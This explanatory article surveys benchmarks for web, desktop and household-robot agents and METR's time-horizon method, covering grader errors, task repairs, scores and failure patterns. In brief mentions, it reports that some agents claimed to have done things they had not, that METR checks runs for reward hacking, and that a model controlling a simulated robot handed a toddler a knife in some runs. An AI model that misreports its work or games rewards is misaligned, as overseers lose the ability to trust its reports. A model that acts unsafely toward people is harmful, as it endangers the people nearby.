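The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 14.41%, compared with 78.24% for the five graduate students. Zhou and colleagues at first included a sentence in the instructions telling the model to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Without that sentence, it solved more of the possible tasks but recognised fewer of the impossible ones.

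| | All tasks | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told it could stop | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
| GPT-4, not told | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |
| People, told they could stop | 78.24% | 77.30% | 100% |

GPT-4 was also inconsistent on tasks that differed only in a detail. It solved every version of the task for only four of 61 templates. Some versions are harder than they look. For example, copying one named repository takes a few clicks, while copying all of Facebook's repositories means repeating the same steps many times.

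About eighteen months later, a system designed for business use reached 61.7%, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026). In October 2026, the highest score listed by Steel, which tracks agents' benchmark results, was 74.3%. That score belongs to a February 2026 system built on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, so it probably understates what the newest models could do. It is still below both human baselines, 78% and 88%.

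Some of the rise came from fitting agents to these sites. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examined STeP, which then led the WebArena leaderboard, and found that its developers had written fixed procedures for specific tasks in the test, such as opening a forum user's profile. This is a sensible way to automate a known website, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar one. WebArena has no separate set of hidden tasks to test that.

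Developers also change the test conditions. *Surfer 2* (2025) added short instructions for each category of site and had five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether written answers were correct. Two systems' scores on the same 812 tasks can therefore come from rather different conditions.

### A grader that missed successes

WebArena's original grader was often too strict. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, reproduce results from an earlier study in which people reviewed agents' WebArena runs:

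| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The grader's scores were 12 points too low on average. It also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the human reviewers found GPT-4o clearly better. The grader was too lenient on some runs, since people rejected about 21% of those it had passed.

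*WebArena Verified* is a repaired version of WebArena. Its developers checked all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected graders that didn't match the task. The original grader often just searched the agent's answer for certain text. The new one recognises a value's type and different ways of writing it, and it checks the site's stored data when a task requires a change. Agents must also answer in a fixed format. According to documentation from ServiceNow, a business software company, an agent now has to state why a task failed, such as finding nothing or lacking permission. The old format accepted "N/A" for every impossible task, so an agent could get credit without identifying the problem.

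These changes cut the number of successes wrongly marked as failures by about 11% for the one agent that the developers used for comparison. The developers also selected 137 difficult tasks as a separate test that costs 83% less to run. Scores from the repaired version aren't comparable with the older ones. Even copied websites can become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for only 789 of the tasks because the Wikipedia files needed for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded.

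### OSWorld: a whole desktop

OSWorld runs on a virtual machine (a software copy of a computer) with the Ubuntu operating system. Its programs include the Chrome browser, an email client, the image editor GIMP and LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve more than one program. Many tasks start partway through, with a document already open.

The agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. It writes short Python commands that control the mouse and keyboard, such as `click(300, 540)` to click a point on the screen. It can also declare a task finished or impossible, and 30 of the tasks are impossible.

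In April 2024, the best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of OSWorld tasks, working from the accessibility tree. No model given only screenshots, the input closest to what a person sees, scored above 5.8%. Xie and colleagues found that models had trouble working out exactly where to click. GPT-4 completed about 26% of tasks in everyday programs such as the browser and email client, but only 3% of tasks that combined several programs. People scored between 70% and 75% in every category.

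### Three hundred repairs

By mid-2025, users of OSWorld had reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, spent about two months fixing them with a team of around ten people. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes several kinds of fault:

- **Websites had changed or blocked the agent.** One task required a file that an internet speed-test site no longer offered. Other sites refused automated visitors or showed them a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.
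- **The starting state was wrong.** One task asked the agent to paste an image at the cursor, which a script was supposed to place on the ninth line. If the word processor loaded slowly, the script ran too early and the cursor ended up somewhere else.
- **The grader accepted too few solutions.** When asked to double-space two paragraphs, an agent could reasonably include or skip the empty line between them. The grader accepted only one of these choices.

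The team mostly repaired graders and changed task descriptions only when it had to. When it tested agents again, CoAct-1 scored highest, at 60.76%, while Claude 4 Sonnet without a specialised agent framework scored 43.9%.

The repairs make later scores more trustworthy but harder to compare with earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task in the repaired version. It found that XLANG Lab had changed another 10% of the instructions since July 2025 and that about 10% of tasks still had serious errors. In one task, the agent must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires a pickup time of noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet at 260%, but the grader would accept 10%, which is too small to read.

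### Passing 72%

Agents had passed the human success rate of 72.36% by May 2026. Epoch AI's review, written after the July 2025 repairs, put the best score at almost 70%. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3% in February 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 above the human rate in May. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* shows that the top agent had reached 90.2% by August.

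| Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% | Xie and colleagues |
| July 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.76% | XLANG Lab |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Wizwand |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% | Wizwand |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Top agent | 90.2% | Yutori |

The human testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had never used these programs. Someone who edits images in GIMP every day would presumably do better and work faster. Epoch AI suspects that many of the longest human times, some 15 minutes or more, came from testers learning the software.

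The students also took the test before the repairs. Broken tasks or graders may have caused some of their failures, so the same students might score above 72% on the current version. XLANG Lab still used the old figure as its human benchmark in 2025.

A high score also doesn't necessarily show skill with a mouse. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with a Python script. For example, a script can fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the value above by editing the file directly. This method would be little help in a program that scripts can't control.

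The median OSWorld task needs six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% need more than twenty. About a tenth of the tasks contain serious errors, so a score of 90% means OSWorld is close to saturation.

### Live websites: Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, OpenAI's Operator and an open-source agent called Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a test on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected that the test was too easy, so they built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

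WebVoyager's grader was also a problem because it was a language model that read the agent's final message, and agents sometimes claimed to have done things they had not.

The researchers' replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. Many come from an older collection, Mind2Web. The researchers checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% had become impossible or had outdated reference solutions. They also removed ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against bots. Agents started on the right website and were told not to use Google. At least two people judged each run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

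| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Browser Use's success rate was one-third of the reported figure, no better than that of SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from harder tasks and how much from stricter grading. But the tasks were clearly harder, because the simple search agent, which people graded on both tests, fell from 51% to 22%.

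Agents succeeded much less often on longer tasks. The researchers called a task easy if a person needed at most five steps, medium if it took six to ten, and hard if it took more. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Together with the overall scores, these drops imply average success rates of about 66%, 34% and 19%. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of easy tasks, so it would have seemed nearly perfect on a test made up mainly of short tasks.

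*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for twelve models in two scaffolds. The best was GPT-5 in SeeAct, at 42.3%, well below Operator's earlier score even though GPT-5 is a newer model. Operator was a complete product developed for browsing, while these were general models in basic scaffolds, and the runs may also have been graded differently. The scaffold also had a large effect on cost. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in Browser Use for $1,577 and 36.7% in SeeAct for $246. These results are from 2025, and the best agents can probably do much better now.

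### Long interaction histories

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested whether agents could handle requests that referred back to earlier ones, such as "buy that movie we saved earlier", after doing other things in between. They took 56 tasks that an agent had already completed on live websites and split each into two parts. The agent might first look for hotels near an airport, then later have to find restaurants near "that airport" without being told again which one.

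Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks into the agent's history. The records included the agent's thoughts, its actions and the web addresses it had visited. They brought the history to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. The second part of the task stayed the same length, but the agent had more history to look through and now started on the last unrelated website.

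Without the inserted records, success rates were between 40% and 50%. The results at the longest setting differed considerably by model:

| Model | No unrelated history | 150,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.4% | 2.7% |
| o4-mini | 46.2% | 21.2% |

The paper's summary describes a fall to less than 10%, which is true of GPT-4.1 but not of o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 also did worse with unrelated history, although Llama 4 was tested only up to 75,000 tokens.

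When an agent never returned to the right website, it had usually carried on with the last unrelated task. An agent that should have looked for a park map on the Six Flags site might keep searching for restaurants on Yelp. Across all history lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to get back to the right site in 72% of attempts and o4-mini in 41%. The test therefore measures both how well an agent finds a fact in a long history and how well it leaves a page that suggests a different task. Adding a step in which the model first summarised the relevant history modestly improved the results of three of the four models.

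All four models date from the first half of 2025. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of how agents use past evidence, cites the original drop but doesn't test web agents again, so it remains uncertain whether the models of late 2026 would show as large a drop. The problem is still relevant, though. According to *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), the accessibility tree of a single page often takes 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. An agent that keeps every page it has read could pass 150,000 tokens within a few clicks.

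### Desktop work that takes an hour or more

The best recent evidence on longer work comes from OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. It has 108 tasks that combine desktop programs and web applications. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with under two minutes for the students who did the original OSWorld tasks. According to Epoch AI, tasks have an average of 27 weighted checkpoints, and an agent normally gets up to 500 steps per task. The agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, but it also receives a partial score.

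At the release, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result. It completed 20.6% of the tasks and averaged 54.8% in partial credit, as *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports, while GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. Scores rose within months. Steel and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* list later results:

| System | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original release |
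| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Run by Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic modified some tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Subset of tasks that work offline |

Close rankings are unreliable because test conditions differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that the model sets a new frontier in computer and browser use. Yutori's list places GPT-6 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1, but the two models did not take the same test.

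The gap between the two kinds of score is more informative because it shows how far a model gets on the tasks it fails. Claude Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the credit on average on the tasks it did not complete, since (77.9 − 41.7) ÷ (100 − 41.7) = 0.62. The same calculation gives 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even allowing for the modified grading, the newer model seems to finish more tasks and to get further in the ones it fails. To get finished results, though, a person still has to find and repair what is missing in more than half of the tasks.

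### How web and desktop agents fail

Reviewers have categorized agents' failures in several of these tests. The agents used models released between 2023 and 2025, so the proportion of failures in each category is probably different now.

Misreading the page was a major problem for the first desktop agents, which often clicked in the wrong place or were confused by an unexpected window. Later agents more often found the right controls but set them incorrectly. In Online-Mind2Web, 57.7% of Operator's failures involved filters or sorting, and Xue and colleagues noticed that the agent often overlooked limits on numbers and dates. Another 19.6% were navigation errors.

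Agents can also forget a requirement partway through a task. Chung and colleagues describe an agent asked to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas. It remembered which cruise line's website to use but forgot the route, ran a general search and declared the task finished.

Agents in all three studies sometimes stopped too soon. GPT-4 gave up on WebArena tasks that it wrongly judged impossible, and some agents in Online-Mind2Web filled in a form but never pressed "Submit". In the long-history study, agents ended the task too early in 3% to 16% of attempts, depending on the model.

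Failing to stop was more common there. In about 44% of attempts, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini ran out of steps while stuck repeating themselves. Telling them to recognise loops and try something else often didn't help. Other runs ended with the agent still searching the wrong part of a site. In Online-Mind2Web, failed runs by Operator, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.7 took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones.

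Blocked access is harder to measure, because benchmark designers try to remove it. Online-Mind2Web leaves out heavily protected sites, and XLANG Lab replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with a competitor that was easier for agents to reach. WebArena's copied sites never block anyone. An agent working for a real customer would meet these barriers, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily be able or allowed to get past them. Ordinary faults also lower success rates, which dropped significantly when *WAREX* added network errors and unexpected pop-ups to otherwise unchanged tasks from WebArena, WebVoyager and a third test.

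## Household robots: the BEHAVIOR challenge and tests on real machines

The best robot systems still fail at about half of the household chores they attempt, even in simulation. The main test is the annual BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which robots attempt full-length chores in simulated homes. The winner completed 12.4% of its attempts in 2025 and 48.2% in 2026. People steering the same robot by remote control averaged about six minutes per chore. Tests on physical robots are smaller and harder to compare. In one company's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, robots completed 56% of their attempts at chores such as making a bed.

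### Chores as lists of conditions

The challenge uses tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 everyday activities, from turning on a radio to cleaning a bathroom. Researchers at Stanford University built the set around what people most want robots to do. According to Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* (2025), the activities take place in 50 simulated settings, including houses, gardens and restaurants, with more than 10,000 kinds of objects and furnishings to handle. The simulator also models liquids, soft materials and changes such as food cooking.

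The robot is a simulated version of the Galaxea R1 Pro, a real robot with a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms with two-fingered grippers. It has cameras on its head and wrists and senses its joint positions, but it receives no touch data.

The researchers wrote each activity's goal conditions as logical expressions. A simplified shopping chore, invented here for illustration, could have four:

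`inside(milk, fridge) and inside(eggs, fridge) and inside(cereal, cupboard) and on(bread, counter)`

For each item, the robot has to drive to the bag, grasp the item, carry it to the right place, open a door if necessary and let go. Suppose it puts away the milk, cereal and bread but drops the eggs behind the table. The attempt fails because only three of the four conditions hold, but its Q-score, the challenge's measure of partial credit, is 3/4 = 0.75. When a goal allows several solutions, such as either of two shelves, the grader uses the one that gives the robot the most credit.

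The organisers ranked entrants by Q-score because it distinguishes weak systems from one another better than a success rate does. But very different results can produce the same average. One 2026 entrant, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), averaged 0.70 both on cooking a frozen pie and on tidying a bathroom. It cooked the pie in seven of ten attempts and scored zero in the other three. It finished the bathroom only twice, but averaged 62.5% of the credit in the other eight attempts.

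If $s$ is the success rate and $p$ is the average credit on failed attempts, then

$$Q = s + (1-s)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{Q-s}{1-s}.$$

### The 2025 results

The first challenge used 50 of the activities. Teams could train their robots on 10,000 demonstrations, 200 per task, recorded by human operators using remote control (BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025)). The final test used ten hidden versions of each task, which changed where the robot and the relevant objects started but not the house. The contest therefore did not test whether a robot could cope with an unfamiliar home.

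Eighteen teams entered. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives the hidden-test results, from which the last column follows by the formula above:

| Place | Team | Full success | Q-score | Average credit on failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot Learning Collective | 12.4% | 0.260 | 16% |
| 2 | Comet (NVIDIA Research) | 11.4% | 0.251 | 16% |
| 3 | SimpleAI Robot | 10.8% | 0.159 | 6% |
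| 4 | The North Star | 7.6% | 0.120 | 5% |

The top three teams had almost the same success rates, completing 62, 57 and 54 of 500 attempts. SimpleAI Robot's Q-score was much lower because it met few of the conditions in the attempts it failed. This could happen if the system could do some chores and made almost no progress on the rest, but the leaderboard has no results by task to confirm it.

### How the leading teams trained their robots

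Both leading teams started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Such a model turns camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of movements. The teams trained it further to imitate the human operators.

In *Openpi Comet* (2025), training on one task at a time produced successes on only two tasks. The number rose as the Comet team trained a single model on 7, 10 and then all 50 tasks, and the final system completed 22 of the 50. The team also let the robot practise from slightly altered starting positions and added its successful runs to the training data, which raised the Q-score on the public test versions from 0.19 to 0.22.

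Robot Learning Collective worked on a memory problem. A closed fridge can look the same in a robot's camera image before and after the robot puts food away. The team trained its model to estimate which stage of the task it had reached and to use that estimate when choosing its next movement.

The demonstrations caused another problem because they showed only successful work. Robot Learning Collective found that the robot often missed an object, closed its gripper on nothing and didn't try again. No operator had shown it how to reopen the gripper after a miss. The team added a simple rule that opened a fully closed gripper, and the robot then often recovered.

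### The 2026 challenge

The second challenge was larger and gave robots less time:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Demonstrations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Hidden versions per task | 10 | 20 |
| Time limit, as a multiple of the average demonstration | 2 | 1.5 |

The time limit counted only simulated time, and the simulation paused while the system decided what to do. A separate limit on computing time allowed about 10.85 hours for one attempt at the longest task, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026). The organisers ran the hidden test only for the top few entries. They also banned teams from repeating attempts and submitting only the best ones.

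*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* lists the leading results:

| Place | Team | Full success | Q-score | Average credit on failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | 48.2% | 0.683 | 39% |
| 2 | IF1001 | 41.2% | 0.615 | 35% |
| 3 | Cyber | 39.6% | 0.596 | 33% |
| 4 | Anyverse | 32.0% | 0.498 | 26% |

Most of the rise can't be explained by the new tasks, though they might have been easier. On the 50 tasks from 2025, IF1001 completed 38.1% of its attempts at the public versions, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, although it had less time. IF1001 replaced π0.5 with a world action model, which predicts how the camera view will change as well as how the robot should move. It also trained small add-ons for groups of tasks and for picking, placing, opening and closing.

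Success still varied enormously between chores. IF1001 attempted each task 30 times in its own tests:

| Task | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 100% | 1.00 |
| Turning on a radio | 67% | 0.67 |
| Putting away toys | 43% | 0.89 |
| Sorting vegetables | 3% | 0.71 |
| Cleaning a trumpet | 0% | 0.00 |

The system also never managed to make a pizza. Ruohan Zhang, one of BEHAVIOR's leaders, had described this to Stanford HAI as one of the easier tasks on the list.

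The final system failed many attempts that earlier configurations had completed. Counting an attempt as solved if any earlier configuration had completed it gives a success rate of 79.5%, almost twice the final system's rate. With one method of speeding up the robot's movements, successful attempts on 60 tasks took an average of 211 seconds, compared with 313 seconds for the human operators.

### How the attempts failed

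Robot Learning Collective came ninth in 2026 with an improved version of its earlier model. The team reviewed failures on the same ten tasks in both years. Full success rose from 20% to 36%, leaving about 80 failures in 2025 and 64 in 2026. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* explains that when a failure had several causes, the team divided it equally among them.

| Cause | Failures in 2025 | Failures in 2026 |
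|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate grasping or placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell over | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

The team traced many of the ordering mistakes to the recordings. Operators had often kept moving after they finished a task, and training on those extra seconds often led the 2025 model to stop too early. The team cut those seconds for 2026. It also limited the robot's torso to positions the operators had used, which may have prevented some falls.

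Grasping and placing did not improve in the same way and accounted for about half of the failures in 2026. That share partly reflects progress elsewhere, because a robot that no longer falls over or skips a step attempts more of the difficult grasps. The failure labels are also subjective.

### General-purpose models in control

In 2026, several teams let general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control robots directly. The model receives camera images and writes short programs that specify where a gripper should go or how far the base should drive. Ordinary control software turns these instructions into joint movements.

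Robot Learning Collective used Astra for 14 tasks on which its own model did badly. Before the test, Astra practised on other versions of the tasks, studied the demonstrations and wrote notes for itself. Its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's model. The comparison favours Astra somewhat, since the team chose these tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in trials. Attempts took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times the simulated time, and cost tens of dollars each.

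Another group gave Astra one attempt at each of the 100 tasks. It completed 37%, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, but needed more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, including preparation. A general-purpose model therefore came close to the second-placed system without any retraining, but it was too expensive for household use.

#### RoboDojo

RoboDojo tests a simulated two-armed robot on 42 tasks, such as inserting tubes into a rack or arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra briefly led the leaderboard. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra did very well on the tasks that required general knowledge and struggled with precise movements, while the best specialised models did the reverse. A few more precision tasks could therefore have changed the ranking.

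Success also depends heavily on how many steps the agent is allowed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let Astra study demonstrations and gave it up to ten times the official number of steps. Its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it could notice a failed grasp and try again. Attempts took more than three hours on average.

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had outperformed other general-purpose models on RoboDojo under the same conditions, as well as most systems built to control robots. The announcement, which thezvi quotes, gives no success rate, and "most" implies that some specialised systems were still better.

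RoboDojo leaves much of a household chore untested because a tabletop robot doesn't have to search several rooms, carry objects between them or keep its balance while reaching into a low cupboard. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine models on a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task and then ten scored attempts in new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and Fable 5.2 completed 43. Every model walked to its goal without disturbing the packages in its way, but the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts. None put any laundry into the washing machine.

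### Physical robots

The closest physical counterpart to BEHAVIOR comes from Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where it had not trained. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of attempts. These are the company's own results, and they cover only three chores for which the robots had received specific training elsewhere, so they don't show that a robot could do 56% of the work in a home.

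Robots on sale still rely on people for harder jobs. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. A success rate for such a robot would mean little without a record of how often the expert stepped in.

In late 2025, Andon Labs had several general-purpose models control a real cleaning robot, which had to find butter and deliver it to a person who had moved. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, compared with 95% for people, according to Telepolis' *Zaklęli LLM-y w ciele robota. Tego się nie spodziewali*.

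A year later, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested Astra on eight physical robots without demonstrations. A person supplied written information about each robot, sometimes including where to grasp an object. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the result. Attempts normally had a 60-minute limit.

Such small numbers of trials leave wide uncertainty. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates the range of true success rates that fit an observed result. The last column applies it to Astra's trials:

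| Task | Successes | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 73–100% |
| Folding cloth, one robot | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| Moving through rooms and searching, one robot | 9 of 23 | 20–61% |
| Inserting a plug, three robots | 0 of 11 | 0–28% |

Astra was clearly better at picking up rigid objects than at inserting plugs, but it tried folding cloth only four times, too few to tell much about how well it does that. The ranges are also valid only if the trials in each row are alike, which is doubtful when they involve several robots.

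Astra was also slow. On a humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run deciding what to do, and one attempt at moving an object took over an hour. Better control software can help. In an experiment by Robocurve, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, with a median time of 4 minutes (Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

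### Why a six-minute chore can be harder than an hour of programming

The best models solve about 95% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, most of which would take a programmer more than fifteen minutes to fix. The best robot system succeeds in fewer than half of its attempts at chores that take a human operator six minutes. The time a person needs for a task is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for AI when comparing software with housework.

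**Touch and fine control.** People feel when an object starts to slip, but the BEHAVIOR robot has to judge this from images and the position of its fingers. In RoboDojo, Astra wrongly took the closing of its fingers as a sign that it had grasped a mug. In the humanoid test, every model that got a box onto a shelf had pressed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. *Introducing Helix 02* describes the touch sensors that Figure has added to its robot's fingertips.

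None of these tests compares the same robot with and without touch sensing, so they don't measure how much it would help. Other changes clearly help, since Comet's success rate on the radio task rose from 30% to 60% with sharper camera images, and Robocurve's improvement came from software alone. Human operators also find some of the precise steps in BEHAVIOR difficult, so the robot's body and controls may be part of the problem.

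Models controlling robots also misread their surroundings and make mistakes they rarely make in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs when it controlled the robot. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate does not show how often such mistakes would happen in a home.

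Programmers have published huge amounts of code, but there is no comparable record of the movements and forces involved in housework. Companies now pay people to produce one. Maniformer, a Chinese company, pays about $12 per usable hour for recordings of housework done with its hand-held grippers, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*.

Figure has the most direct evidence that data matters. When it trained the same model without its collection of human behaviour and kept other conditions constant, success in unfamiliar homes fell from 56% to 9%. Variety seems to matter as well as quantity. Robot Learning Collective's Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten new test versions, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in any of the 199 training demonstrations. The lower shelf probably contributed to the drop, although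 the robot also failed the other three versions.

A robot's mistakes can be hard to undo, since it can't put spilled liquid back into a cup the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. Robot Learning Collective found that a single failed grasp ended many attempts. When the team added scripted recoveries to the training data for the radio task, success rose from about 50% to 60–75%. On another task, the average Q-score rose from 0.267 to 0.367 with human corrections, but the difference was not statistically significant.

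An agent that detects when something has gone wrong can also help. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 alone completed 7 of 100 attempts at five BEHAVIOR tasks, while a system that added a language model as planner and a way to recover from failures completed 37. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of recovery from that of planning.

Astra's gains from extra steps on RoboDojo suggest that a robot can recover from many mistakes in simulation, where it can keep trying without physical damage. Physical robots have less room for error. In Astra's trials, the gripper touched a table while folding cloth and triggered a protective stop, and an arm shut down after a collision while inserting a plug. The torso of a real Galaxea R1 Pro, the robot model used in BEHAVIOR, overheated and ended both attempts at collecting flowers.

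## METR's time horizon: task length in human working time

Within software, human working time predicts an AI agent's success fairly well, though it is a poor way to compare housework with programming. METR uses this relationship to calculate an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. By METR's measurements, the horizon of the best models rose from about two seconds in 2019 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026. In November 2026, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The longest horizons are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

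### Tasks, people and runs

The method needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard. GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs in 2025. No existing benchmark had questions easy enough for one and hard enough for the other, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Kwa and colleagues therefore combined three sets, with 170 tasks in total:

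- 66 short tasks called SWAA, each a single step from a software developer's work that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that includes most of the longer work
- the seven machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench, each set for eight hours

One of the longer tasks is to speed up a Python program by moving calculations to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes another in which a program must process payments and avoid duplicates, even when two records of the same payment come from different time zones and have gone through several currency conversions. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is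 23 hours and 37 minutes.

METR measures a task's length by hiring skilled professionals to do it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours rather than five. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

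To test an agent, METR first tries the new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on time and tokens. The original study used about eight runs per task for each model, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs, which could in theory finish in a day but usually take one to two weeks because equipment breaks down and some tasks need repairs.

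Before using the results, METR reviews runs that may involve reward hacking and corrects the scores where necessary. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, since an agent that ran out might have solved the task with more. These checks matter most for the longest tasks, which are so few that a handful of wrong scores could change the result considerably.

### The curve

Each run gives two pieces of information: how long the task takes a person, and whether the agent succeeded. METR uses them to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

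$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success and $t$ is the time a person needs for the task. For each model, the fit gives the 50% time horizon $h$ and a number $\beta$ that determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

When a task is as long as the horizon ($t = h$), the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, doubling a task's length from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from eight hours to sixteen.

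The same equation is easier to use when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

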